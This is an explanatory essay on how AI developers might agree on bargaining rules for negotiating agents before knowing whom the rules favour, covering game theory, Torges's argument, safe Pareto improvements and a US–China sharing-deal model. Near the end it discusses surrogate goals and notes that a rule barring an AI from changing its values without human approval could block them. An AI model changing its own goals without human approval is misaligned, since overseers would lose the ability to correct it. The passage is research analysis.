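# Agreeing on Cooperation Rules for AI Agents Before Developers Know Whom the Rules Will Favour

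## What has to be agreed, and what it means not to know one's position

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a task for a person or company with little supervision. Companies have started to let such agents bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) cites Walmart, which in 2022 began using software from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts. When the agents on the two sides come from different developers, they need compatible cooperation rules for dividing gains, making commitments and responding to a breach. Some researchers argue that developers should settle these rules before any developer can tell whom a given rule will favour.

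Suppose one company's purchasing agent is buying a machine part worth $100 to the company, and another company's sales agent can supply it at a production cost of $60. Any price in between leaves both companies better off, with a total gain of $40 to divide. The purchasing agent's rule splits this gain equally, which gives a price of $80. The sales agent's developer also chose an equal split, but only after the seller recovers its past development costs, which are $20 for this part. That gives a price of $90. Both rules reflect defensible ideas of fairness. But if each agent refuses any offer worse for its company than its own rule prescribes, there is no sale, and the companies forgo the $40.

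An agent may have reason to refuse an unfair deal even when accepting would leave it better off than having no deal. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that an agent that accepts any terms is easy to exploit, so a developer may build in a commitment to reject unfair offers, or the agent may acquire one in training.

Recent commercial models seldom break off in this way. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, paired flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as buyer and seller, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in a contract. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) likewise reports that agents reach agreement easily, but that efficient and even-handed agreements are much harder to reach. Liang and Xu had, however, told their agents to refuse only loss-making contracts, so the agents had no standard of fairness to defend. When models bargained against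 copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Models from different developers thus already lean towards different divisions, even if they do not yet insist on them. A company has some reason to make its agent insist on a favourable division, because in the roughly 120,000 negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues ran on an older small model, dominant agents claimed more when they closed a deal.

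### Bach or Stravinsky

Game theory models this difficulty with a simple game called "Bach or Stravinsky". Two people want to spend an evening together at a concert. One prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go to the other's favourite together than to their own alone. They choose at the same time. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) applies this game to companies that train negotiating systems separately and release them without agreeing on how the systems should bargain with each other. The paper gives the following payoffs, with the first player's number first.

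| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric version | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In pure coordination the players care only about matching, as drivers do when they choose a side of the road. If they can talk, a single suggestion is enough to settle the choice. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players would rather attend either concert together than miss each other, but each gains more from a different concert. Disagreement over which of several mutually beneficial rules to adopt is called distributional conflict. It can leave both players worse off than if one had given way. In the equilibrium where each player randomises, each picks their favourite concert three times in five. They then meet only 48% of the time and receive an average payoff of 1.2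 each, although either could have received 2 by deferring to the other.

Tossing a coin that both players can see resolves the symmetric game fairly, giving each player an average of 2.5. The asymmetric version is harder because respectable principles favour different outcomes. Maximising the total favours Bach, which gives 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. Protecting the worse-off player favours Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 rather than 1. Maximising the product of the two players' gains, a rule that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, favours the coin toss, whose average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, against 4 for either concert. None of these principles refers to a particular player, but maximising the total is best for the first player and protecting the worse-off is best for the second.

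Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents on a repeated form of the asymmetric game and then paired agents from separate training runs. Pairs lost a little when both agents followed the same principle and a great deal when they followed different ones. Agents that could switch between principles did better, and failed only when the two sides had no principle in common. However, when an agent that can switch meets one that cannot, it ends up following the other's principle, so a developer acting alone has a reason to build agents that cannot switch.

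Having the same developer on both sides does not reliably solve the problem either. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of one language model in games without communication. In two-player games, the copies mostly beat the equilibrium benchmark when they only had to match each other's choices. But copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell below it in battle of the sexes, the older name for the concert game.

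### The value of having no deal

How a rule treats a party depends on what the party could get elsewhere. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, measures a party's gain as the value of the deal minus the payoff the party can secure if talks fail. The disagreement point is the pair of these fallback payoffs, one for each side. Nash's bargaining solution of 1950, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises it, predicts an equal division when the disagreement point is symmetric. If a second buyer offers $70 for the machine part, the seller can count on gaining $10 without the first buyer. Only $30 then remains to divide, and an equal split raises the price from $80 to $85. The same rule gives the seller more because the seller's position has changed. A party's position is whatever decides how a rule treats it: its capability, its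 market share and its alternatives to agreement.

Agents do not always respond to their bargaining position as theory predicts. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale in which both sides were better off with any price between $225,000 and $235,000 than with no sale. The median human deal was at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini, playing both roles, typically settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole gain. When the researchers varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, the models' prices did not change in any consistent way. These were small models, and stronger ones may respond more to leverage.

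Without a deal, a party often faces a gamble. A party is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and its certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on bargains made before advanced AI transforms the economy, gives the example of even odds of 10,000 units of resources or 1 unit, an average of about 5,000. Suppose the party values every tenfold increase equally (its utility is logarithmic). As powers of ten, 10,000 counts as 4 and 1 counts as 0, so the average is 2, which corresponds to 100 units. This is the party's certainty equivalent, about a fiftieth of the gamble's average, and the party would trade the gamble for any guaranteed amount above it.

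### Choosing behind a veil

A party that does not know its future position faces a gamble whenever it chooses a rule. Philosophers and economists have made this into a method by asking which rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are or how they will fare. *The constitution as a utilitarian contract*, a survey chapter on constitutional theory, places both the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls in this tradition, though the two reach different conclusions.

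Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of occupying every position and has the chooser maximise expected utility. In the asymmetric concert game, the chooser therefore picks Bach, which is worth 4 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 2.5, over Stravinsky, which is worth 2 to everybody. Rawls holds that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities. Because the stakes are high and they cannot choose again, he argues that they should pick the rule under which the worst-off position is best. They would therefore pick Stravinsky, since the worst position is worth 2 under Stravinsky and 1 under Bach.

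Risk aversion explains part of the difference between them. If the payoffs are money and the chooser has logarithmic utility, as in Forethought's example, even odds of 4 or 1 are worth exactly as much as a certain 2, so the chooser is indifferent between the concerts. Anyone more risk-averse sides with Rawls. Two developers who are equally ignorant of their positions may therefore still want different rules if one is more afraid of a bad result.

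In the symmetric game, the veil removes the conflict between the players. A player with an equal chance of being either concertgoer expects 2.5 from both "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky", so what remains is a game of pure coordination.

Actual negotiators choose rules behind a veil of uncertainty rather than a complete veil, meaning that they are partly but not wholly uncertain about their future position. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this idea in 1962. Partial uncertainty leaves part of the conflict in place. If a developer thinks it 70% likely that it will be the player who prefers Bach, "always Bach" is worth 2.7 to it and "always Stravinsky" is worth 2.3. The difference is 0.4, compared with zero at even odds and 1 when the developer is certain. Either rule is still far better than failing to agree, which is worth zero.

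### What a developer may not know

Besides its position, a developer may not know how a rule will work in practice, or what it will want by the time the rule matters. Torges similarly lists developers' uncertainty about their values, the bargaining principles they prefer and the consequences of particular agreements. He expects all of this uncertainty to narrow the differences between the options. That seems right for uncertainty about position, but less clear for the other kinds.

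A party can be at a disadvantage for some time without knowing it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. In the version that counted, the agents closed 186 deals with no human intervention. In parallel versions, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, at a median price of $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. The stakes were small and the participants were colleagues, and a developer with thousands of transactions on record would notice a disadvantage sooner.

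The effects of a rule are hard to predict because an agent's results depend on its counterpart. In Liang and Xu's tests, buyers running on Alibaba's flagship model took 91% of the gain when the seller was a copy of the same model. When that model sold to the other two developers' flagships, it kept only 27%. A developer that had tested a rule only on its own models would have badly misjudged the result. Behaviour also changes between versions of a model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. This uncertainty hides who will gain from a rule, which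 may make the rule easier to accept, but it also means that developers could agree on a rule that does not do what any of them intended.

A developer's wants can also change. A company that sells shopping assistants to consumers would like rules that favour buyers, but it will regret them if it later earns most of its money from merchants. Uncertainty about future wants is a reason to wait. Forethought starts from the widely held view that people should delay lasting agreements until they have reflected on their beliefs and values, but points out that some deals become impossible once the parties know how things have turned out. Not knowing one's position is therefore a reason to hurry, and a developer will usually be unsure of both its position and its future wants.

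### Ease, erosion and compliance

The argument for agreeing early depends on whether not knowing their positions makes it easier for parties to agree, how fast that advantage fades as positions become known, and whether the parties keep the rule once they know whom it favours. These questions apply to constitutions, treaties and technical standards as well as to agreements between AI developers.

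Even if rules are easier to agree on before developers know their positions, it is unclear how long that opportunity lasts. In the concert game, the conflict grows steadily as the odds become less even, but developers may learn their positions suddenly or at different times. A developer that privately sees itself pulling ahead may start to bargain for its own advantage while the others still believe the odds are even.

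Parties that agree on a rule may not comply with it later. Torges points out that agreements in coordination games largely enforce themselves, since a player who deserts the agreed concert ends up alone. This holds as long as the disagreement point stays low. If the agreed concert gives the second player 2, and that player later finds other company worth 2.5, the player does better by leaving. As a remedy, some decision theorists have proposed designing "updateless" agents, which keep to the policy that looked best before they learned their position. For parties without this disposition, Forethought describes the starkest case, in which a power becomes confident of taking most resources for itself and so has a strong reason to defect, whatever it signed while the odds were even.

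## Torges's argument that developers can agree more easily than their AI systems

In March 2021 Torges argued for early agreement between developers in an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce conflict between powerful AI systems. He is concerned with systems far more capable than today's purchasing agents, and with failures far worse than a lost sale. He draws a parallel with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when both governments came close to total nuclear war even though each would have regarded it as a catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender. Torges infers that AI systems could serve their developers' wishes faithfully and still end up in a ruinous conflict with one another, and he doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to prevent it.

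### Why the agents may not settle on a rule themselves

Developers who work separately can produce agents with incompatible bargaining rules. An agent usually does well against counterparts similar to those it met in training, but separate training doesn't ensure that similarity. The agents may differ in what they consider a fair division, as in Bach or Stravinsky. They may also differ in their priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it receives the relevant information. If one agent believes its threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff, they can end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Torges suggests that incidental features of training, even the random numbers it starts from, could determine such beliefs.

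Experiments on learning agents can easily miss this difficulty. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* that the usual test environments have only one cooperative outcome, on which all the agents can agree.

Torges cites evidence about people from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In the research he cites, average offers ranged from 42 to 48% among Western university students and from 25 to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. People with different upbringings seem to learn different ideas of an acceptable offer. Most studies that paired players from different cultures also found that they cooperated less than players from the same culture. Torges considers this weak evidence because the studies did not carefully separate the effects of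 incompatible habits from those of distrust of strangers.

Torges argues that even more capable agents that notice the mismatch may not adopt a common rule, because choosing one is itself a bargaining problem. Suppose one agent divides gains equally and another divides them by market share. They could draw lots between the two rules, but then they would have to agree on the odds, and the agent with the larger market share could demand better odds for its own rule. Every way of choosing favours somebody, so Torges speaks of "incompatibility problems all the way down". He accepts that many agents may be reasonable enough to work out a fair rule together, but nothing guarantees that training will make them so, and training may already have given them strong preferences between rules.

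Developers face this regress too, since they also have to choose a common rule and any choice will favour one of them. Torges needs a further reason to think they can stop it.

### What developers gain from knowing less

Torges argues that developers can agree more easily because they know less than their agents will. They cannot foresee well which rule will favour them, so the available rules look about equally good. They can see much more clearly that conflict between their systems would be very harmful. When the rules seem similar and having no common rule seems very bad, the choice resembles pure coordination, and talking may be enough to settle it. An agent that bargains later, with better forecasts, can see who gains from each rule. In a footnote, Torges allows that an agent designed not to look far ahead might share the developers' advantage, provided it looks far enough ahead to see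 the danger of conflict.

He adds that human psychology makes agreement easier. People feel losses more strongly than gains and respond weakly to the size of the stakes, so he expects them to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a larger share. But insensitivity to scale could also make agreement harder. A manager who does not feel the difference between a large loss and an enormous one may not see why a remote catastrophe justifies months of talks with a competitor.

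Negotiators may even benefit from not knowing which deals are possible. Torges quotes a 1989 passage by Oran Young, a political scientist who studied how states create international regimes, the rules and procedures for managing a shared problem such as fishing or pollution. Young writes that negotiators who know the full range of possible deals immediately turn to tactics for securing the one that suits them best. Those who do not know the range have to explore it together, looking for any arrangement that helps both sides, and are less likely to end in stalemate. In *The politics of international regime formation*, an article also published in 1989, Young develops this idea into a model he calls institutional bargaining.

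AI developers, like Young's negotiators, are behind a veil of uncertainty, a term Young uses in his later article *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991). Each developer knows its present products and market share, but not how a rule for future agents would affect it.

Because of this ignorance, the parties may settle for one deal when another would have left both better off. Young compares the result to "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. If 100 is available and the parties settle for 45 each, they waste 10, whereas a stalemate may waste all 100. With advanced AI, even the waste from such a deal could be enormous, and Torges notes that under some ethical views it would be a tragedy.

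Parties can improve an inferior deal later. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, report that the first arrangements to protect the ozone layer, the Mediterranean and the Baltic Sea were grossly inadequate, and that the parties strengthened them as they learned more about the problem. But parties that have learned more may also know better whom each change would favour.

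### Equal shares or market share

A small example shows how much ignorance the argument needs. Two developers, A and B, must choose a rule before their agents divide a gain of 100. One rule splits the gain equally. The other divides it by market share, which will be 80 to 20, but neither developer knows who will have the larger share. Both have square-root utility, so four times as much money is worth only twice as much to them.

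The equal split guarantees each developer 50, which has a utility of √50, or 7.07. The market-share rule gives each an equal chance of getting 80 or 20, which has an expected utility of ½√80 + ½√20, or 6.71. Both prefer the equal split, so they have nothing to bargain about. Two risk-neutral developers, who care only about the average amount they receive, would find the rules equally good and face a pure coordination problem.

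Now suppose both developers come to think A is more likely to be the larger. If the chance of this is *p*, the market-share rule is worth *p*√80 + (1 − *p*)√20 to A. Since √80 is twice √20, this equals 4.47 × (1 + *p*), which exceeds the equal split's 7.07 once *p* is above 58%. A then prefers the market-share rule, while B still prefers the equal split. If A is risk-neutral, it switches as soon as *p* exceeds 50%. A large company whose shareholders hold many investments may be close to risk-neutral, so even a slight expected lead could make it switch.

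The developers can still agree beyond 58%, but on other terms. The table gives each developer's certainty equivalent for the market-share rule, and the last column shows which fixed splits both developers prefer to that rule.

| Chance that A will be larger | Certainty equivalent for A | Certainty equivalent for B | Fixed amounts for A that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 to 55.0 |
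| 60% | 51.2 | 39.2 | 51.2 to 60.8 |
| 70% | 57.8 | 33.8 | 57.8 to 66.2 |
| 90% | 72.2 | 24.2 | 72.2 to 75.8 |

At 70%, any fixed split that gives A between about 58 and 66 is better for both developers than the market-share rule. A gives up part of its expected gain for certainty, and B avoids a likely result of 20. An equal split is no longer better for both, so the developers lose the chance to agree on impartial terms well before they lose the chance to agree at all.

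The new terms are harder to negotiate because a split of 62 to 38 has to specify which developer receives 62. Within the range, A will press for a share of 66, while B will try to limit A to 58. The range also depends on risk aversion. If both developers are risk-neutral, the market-share rule is worth 62 to A and 38 to B at these odds. Those amounts add up to 100, so no fixed split can improve on the rule for both.

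These ranges assume that the market-share rule applies if the developers agree on nothing else. If they would instead be left with nothing, as in the worst cases Torges considers, they have a much stronger reason to agree, because each would lose far more from failing to agree than from accepting the other's preferred rule. At 70%, the market-share rule is worth 7.60 to A and 5.81 to B, while the equal split is worth 7.07 to each and having no rule is worth zero.

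### When ignorance gets in the way

In the example, a risk-averse developer likes the equal split because it replaces a gamble with a certain amount. The same caution can make it refuse to sign. Suppose the proposed rule gives each developer an even chance of 80 or 20, and each is sure of 46 without the rule. Because they are risk-averse, each values the gamble no more than a certain 45, so both refuse the rule, although it would bring them 50 on average.

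Ignorance therefore makes developers more likely to agree when it makes having no deal look risky, but less likely when the deal itself looks risky. Torges is considering conflicts so destructive that almost any common rule would be better. If agents that trade machine parts have no common rule, the result may be only a lost sale or a negotiation handled by a human, so a developer can wait until it understands the terms before signing.

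The effects of a rule for AI agents may be especially hard to foresee. Torges doubts that developers could write the rule directly into their systems, because a trained model's bargaining principles may be only implicit. More realistically, they would agree on rewards, training environments or instructions for the people who train the agents, and hope that compatible behaviour follows. He also proposes tournaments in which systems from different laboratories meet before release. These would reveal incompatible behaviour, but each developer could also learn from them which rules favour it.

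States often make an agreement easier to change when they cannot foresee how it will work. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, collected eight case studies of international institutions. Five supported the conjecture that greater uncertainty about the state of the world leads to more flexible agreements, and none contradicted it. Because the case studies were about how states design institutions, they provide little evidence about how often uncertainty stops states from agreeing at all. But they suggest that developers might accept a rule without knowing whom it will favour only if it came with a way out, which the losing side would later have reason to use.

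Developers may also be uncertain and yet each expect to win. If A and B each think they have a 60% chance of being larger, each values the market-share rule at 51.2, and no fixed division of 100 gives both that much. They would readily agree on the market-share rule, but one would be mistaken and end up with 20. Such optimism could also prevent agreement if each developer prefers to wait because it expects a stronger bargaining position later.

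Torges does not test his claim about ignorance. He offers a toy model in which two developers who understand the problem play a Bach or Stravinsky game. In a footnote, he sets aside the case where uncertainty has turned their game into one of pure coordination, because the developers would then agree as long as they knew about the problem, could communicate and could coordinate with little effort.

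The model shows how developers might fare if the conflict over rules remains. If one developer chooses first and the other can see the choice, the second does best to follow. If they choose at the same time, as in a close race, their choices may not match. If they choose repeatedly, as when companies release one version after another, each may hold out, hoping the other will give way. Torges concludes that coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead.

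Together with his claim about ignorance, this suggests that agreement is easiest either before anyone can tell who will lead or after the leader is obvious. It would be harder in between, when developers know enough to want different rules but not enough for one of them to give way.

International experience gives the argument partial support. Levy and colleagues think it is misleading to picture states that create a regime as choosing among known efficient deals, which fits Young's account. But they add that in other cases the states knew fairly clearly what each option would bring them, so ignorance is not necessary for agreement. States have also taken two decades or more to agree on terms, as they did for Antarctica, the northern fur seal and relations between East and West in Europe. AI developers could learn their positions much sooner than that.

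Somewhat more encouragingly, Levy and colleagues find that established regimes often survive shifts in power, which suggests that parties may keep a rule once their positions change. Postwar international trade rules, for example, outlasted the decline of American economic dominance from the 1970s, although members adapted the rules and sometimes acted against them. Torges concedes, however, that a change of leadership could alter how much a party values an earlier agreement, even one that should largely enforce itself.

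### Reducing the cost of failure instead

Torges's post announcing his article on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments. In later work, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk share his concern about incompatible rules but look for a remedy that requires less agreement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, describes changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they began with. The parties do not need to agree on what division is fair, because each can keep making the same demands as before.

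One method is a simulated conflict. Suppose two agents each demand 60 of a contested 100, and a war would destroy three-quarters of it, leaving 20 for the winner and 5 for the loser. The agents could commit to bargaining exactly as they would have otherwise and, if their demands clash, to honouring the result of a simulated war. If the winner of the simulation takes 80 and the loser 20, both do better than in a real war.

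The agents still have to agree on a method, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that they might insist on different ones, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. An agent might also demand more once failure does less harm, and a counterpart that expects this may refuse to take part. One proposed condition is that an agent must make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had declined to join. Earlier work by DiGiovanni and colleagues identified cases in which every agent would choose to take part, but it assumed that agents can verify how their counterparts would have behaved in other circumstances.

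DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably adopt such methods without outside help. If so, they have less need than Torges supposed for developers to choose a common rule for them. The agenda warns, however, that early commitments by people or AI systems could rule the methods out. For example, two systems might each bind a successor to demanding 60% before checking what the other has done.

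Even a sensible precaution could have this effect. Another method gives an agent's successor a surrogate goal, a new aim that it values slightly more than the original, so that opponents threaten the new aim instead. A developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval. The system could then not adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to approve the change.

DiGiovanni therefore wants AI companies to keep these options open where doing so is easy. Surrogate goals may work only if they come before any other bargaining commitment. If so, developers would have a reason to act early even if they already knew who was ahead. An early agreement on dividing gains could also do harm if it bound the agents before their developers had considered surrogate goals.

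## Forethought's model of a sharing deal made before the winner is known

Torges does not measure how much ignorance helps developers agree, but Forethought's March 2026 essay on locking in agreements early quantifies a similar idea for states rather than companies. Its author, the researcher Fin Moorhouse, previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Longview Philanthropy.

Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China are approaching an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast. Both believe that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take nearly everything. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner will control 10,000 and the loser will keep 1. Both countries have logarithmic utility in resources. While still unsure who will win, they can agree to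 take 5,000 units each.

Under the agreement, each power gives up the chance of having everything to escape the risk of having almost nothing. Total resources stay the same, since the winner would have had the 10,000 units anyway. Moorhouse compares the agreement to insuring a house against lightning, which is possible only before the lightning strikes.

### How much the deal is worth

Suppose both powers agree that the United States has a chance *p* of winning. On the logarithmic scale, 10,000 units count as 4 and 1 unit counts as 0, so the race is worth 4*p* to the United States and 4(1 − *p*) to China. Converting these values back into units gives certainty equivalents of 10⁴ᵖ and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power has received its certainty equivalent:

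*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

The surplus is still large even when one power is 90% sure of winning, because that power would rather have 4,000 units for certain than take a one-in-ten risk of being left with just one unit.

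The United States accepts an even split as long as 5,000 units are worth at least as much to it as the race. The logarithm of 5,000 is 3.70, so the condition is 4*p* ≤ 3.70, or *p* ≤ 92.5%, where *p* is the American chance of winning. The same limit applies to China's chance, so both accept an even split when the American chance is between about 8 and 92%. Outside this range they can still make a deal, but its terms must favour the leader. At 99%, the United States demands at least 91% of everything.

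Equal terms therefore suit both sides for much longer here than in the market-share example, where they stopped doing so at 58%. The smaller developer in that example still received 20 of the 100, but a power that loses this race keeps only one unit in ten thousand.

### What happens while the parties wait

Moorhouse argues that the expected surplus falls as information arrives, whatever the current odds. His proof combines a fact about beliefs with a fact about the surplus.

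Rational parties cannot expect their shared estimate to move in a particular direction. If they expected tomorrow's evidence to favour the United States, they would already have raised *p* today. Today's estimate is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale:

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ

The surplus, drawn as a graph against *p*, is an arch with its top at even odds. A curve of this shape is concave, meaning that a step towards the nearer end always lowers the surplus by more than an equal step the other way could raise it. In symbols, the second derivative is negative everywhere:

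*S*″(*p*) = −16(ln 10)²(10⁴ᵖ + 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾) < 0

For any concave function, the average of its values is no higher than its value at the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. It follows that

E[*S*(*p*ₜ₊₁) | *p*ₜ] ≤ *S*(*p*ₜ)

Suppose the odds are even and the powers are waiting for news that will move the American chance to either 90% or 10%. The surplus is 98.0% of the total today and will be 60.2% after the news either way. It falls because any news makes even odds less even. Waiting also lowers the surplus on average when the news might bring the odds closer together. In a new calculation with the same formula, the American chance is 80% and will move to 65% or 95% with equal probability. The surplus is 84.1% before the news and will either rise to 95.8% or drop to 36.9%, for an average of 66.3%.

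Economists have known since Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 work that information can destroy opportunities for insurance, though it can also be useful. *The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models people who own machinery of unknown productivity and cannot buy insurance. If nobody knows whose machinery is good, everyone can sell at the same price and spread the risk. Public information ends this trade but lets people adjust how much they work. Which effect matters more depends on how costly each kind of adjustment is. AI developers face a similar choice, since waiting would help them design agents for the market that emerges.

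### How much waiting costs

The fall in the surplus overstates what the parties lose by waiting, because a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. The essay does not calculate this loss, but it follows from the same assumptions. If the powers always split the surplus equally, each gets 5,000 at even odds. If they wait until the odds are 90 to 10, the side that the news favours gets 6,989 and the other gets 3,011. Before the news, each side still expects 5,000 on average, but the gamble has a certainty equivalent of only 4,587. Waiting therefore reduces the deal's value to each side by 8%, while the surplus shrinks by 39%. The surplus shrinks more mainly because the leader's fallback improves, which also entitles the leader to a larger share.

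Delay causes an enormous loss only if it prevents a deal altogether, because each side values the race at just 100. So the argument for hurrying depends mainly on the risk that the parties will miss their chance to make a deal, for instance because one side wins suddenly.

### Why the weaker side wants to sign first

Moorhouse concludes that, if the rule for splitting the surplus is fixed, the stronger side has reason to wait, while the weaker side wants to sign early rather than hold out in the hope that its luck will turn.

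A new calculation for the case where the United States has an 80% chance of winning shows why. If the powers sign now and split the surplus equally, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait for news that will move the American chance to either 65% or 95%, China will get 4,814 or 1,846 units. It could lose far more than it could gain, and it values the gamble at 2,981 units. The United States will get 5,186 or 8,154 units and values its gamble at 6,503, so it prefers to wait.

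China can persuade the United States not to wait by conceding part of its own share. The two countries' gambles on waiting are together worth 9,484 units, which is 516 less than the total available. If China gives the United States slightly more than 6,503 units now, it keeps almost 3,497, and both do better than by waiting. Compared with an equal split of the surplus, China must concede at least 714 units, and it can concede up to 1,230 before waiting becomes the better choice. Moorhouse infers that both sides should prefer an early deal whatever the odds, so long as they can bargain over such concessions.

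In practice, a concession may affect who wins. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises Plan A, a different proposal for an American–Chinese agreement that would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that the terms that attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make the plan unacceptable in Washington, while terms that preserve a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Moorhouse avoids this problem by making the payment a share of the eventual prize, which leaves the race unaffected. The value of that share still depends on how credible the promise to pay it is.

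### Less caution, smaller stakes and too much confidence

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how risk-averse the parties are and how much the loser keeps. In the table below, the first row follows Forethought and the others are new calculations. The third row gives the winner 9,000 units and the loser 1,000.

| Assumptions | Surplus at 50% | Surplus at 90% | Highest chance at which the leader accepts an even split |
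|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 1 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Square-root utility, loser keeps 1 | 49.0% | 17.6% | 70.4% |
| Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 1,000 | 40.0% | 15.3% | 73.2% |
| No risk aversion, loser keeps 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A party with square-root utility dislikes risk less than one with logarithmic utility. It values an even-odds race at 2,550 units, compared with 100 under logarithmic utility, so it has much less to gain from a deal.

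It is uncertain whether a single winner would take nearly everything. Some leaders talk as if it would. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) quotes Donald Trump on the AI race: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." But the think tank CNAS (2026) also considers a phase in which both states have artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). If the loser would keep a tenth of the total, as in the third row, the surplus is less than half as large.

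The odds may also already be far from even. Forethought's Avi Parrack estimated in October 2026 that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, although nobody knows how that advantage affects its chance of winning.

A more serious difficulty is that Moorhouse assumes both sides agree on the odds. If each instead puts its own chance of winning at 90%, each demands at least 3,981 units, and the surplus is only 20.4%. If they agreed which of them had the 90% chance, the surplus would be 60.2%. When each puts its own chance above 92.5%, each demands more than half, so no division can satisfy both. With square-root utility, the threshold falls to 70.4%. Parties with no risk aversion cannot agree on a division if they are optimistic at all. These figures are also new calculations.

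Information can make a deal possible when optimism is the obstacle. If two powers each put their own chance of winning at 95%, no deal will be acceptable to both until evidence convinces them that the odds are closer. The proof that the expected surplus falls does not cover this case because it assumes that both powers start with the same estimate.

Private knowledge has a similar effect in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017), which models countries that insure one another but can leave the arrangement. A country that privately expects to do badly has reason to claim otherwise, because countries with better prospects outside the arrangement get better terms. Preventing such bluffing is costly. Better public forecasts usually reduce insurance, as Hirshleifer predicted, but they improve it when private information is precise enough. After fitting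 the model to data on 70 countries, Denderski and Stoltenberg estimate that risk sharing would improve ten times as much if countries published what they know as it would if the International Monetary Fund made better forecasts. AI developers know a great deal about their unreleased systems, so it may not be possible to keep them all ignorant of their prospects, and openness may sometimes serve them better.

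Confidence can even help if the parties agree on something other than fixed shares. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the essay, a reader called OscarD suggests that the two powers jointly build a superintelligence to work out which values to follow. Each power could accept this because it believes careful reflection will vindicate its own values. OscarD admits that the proposal is far outside current politics.

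### Enforcing the deal

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the newsletter version of the announcement, objects that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. Moorhouse accepts that reputation and sanctions would not restrain a state that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking a deal.

One of Moorhouse's remedies is for both powers to grow in step and to retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can see how strong the other is, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. He points to the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation. Alternatively, each power could give some authority to AI systems that enforce the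 terms against the power that built them, or the two could jointly build a force to do so. He concedes that a power might develop the decisive technology in secret, and that neither side could easily check what the other's enforcement system was designed to do. He is unsure whether enforcement is possible but "more hopeful than not".

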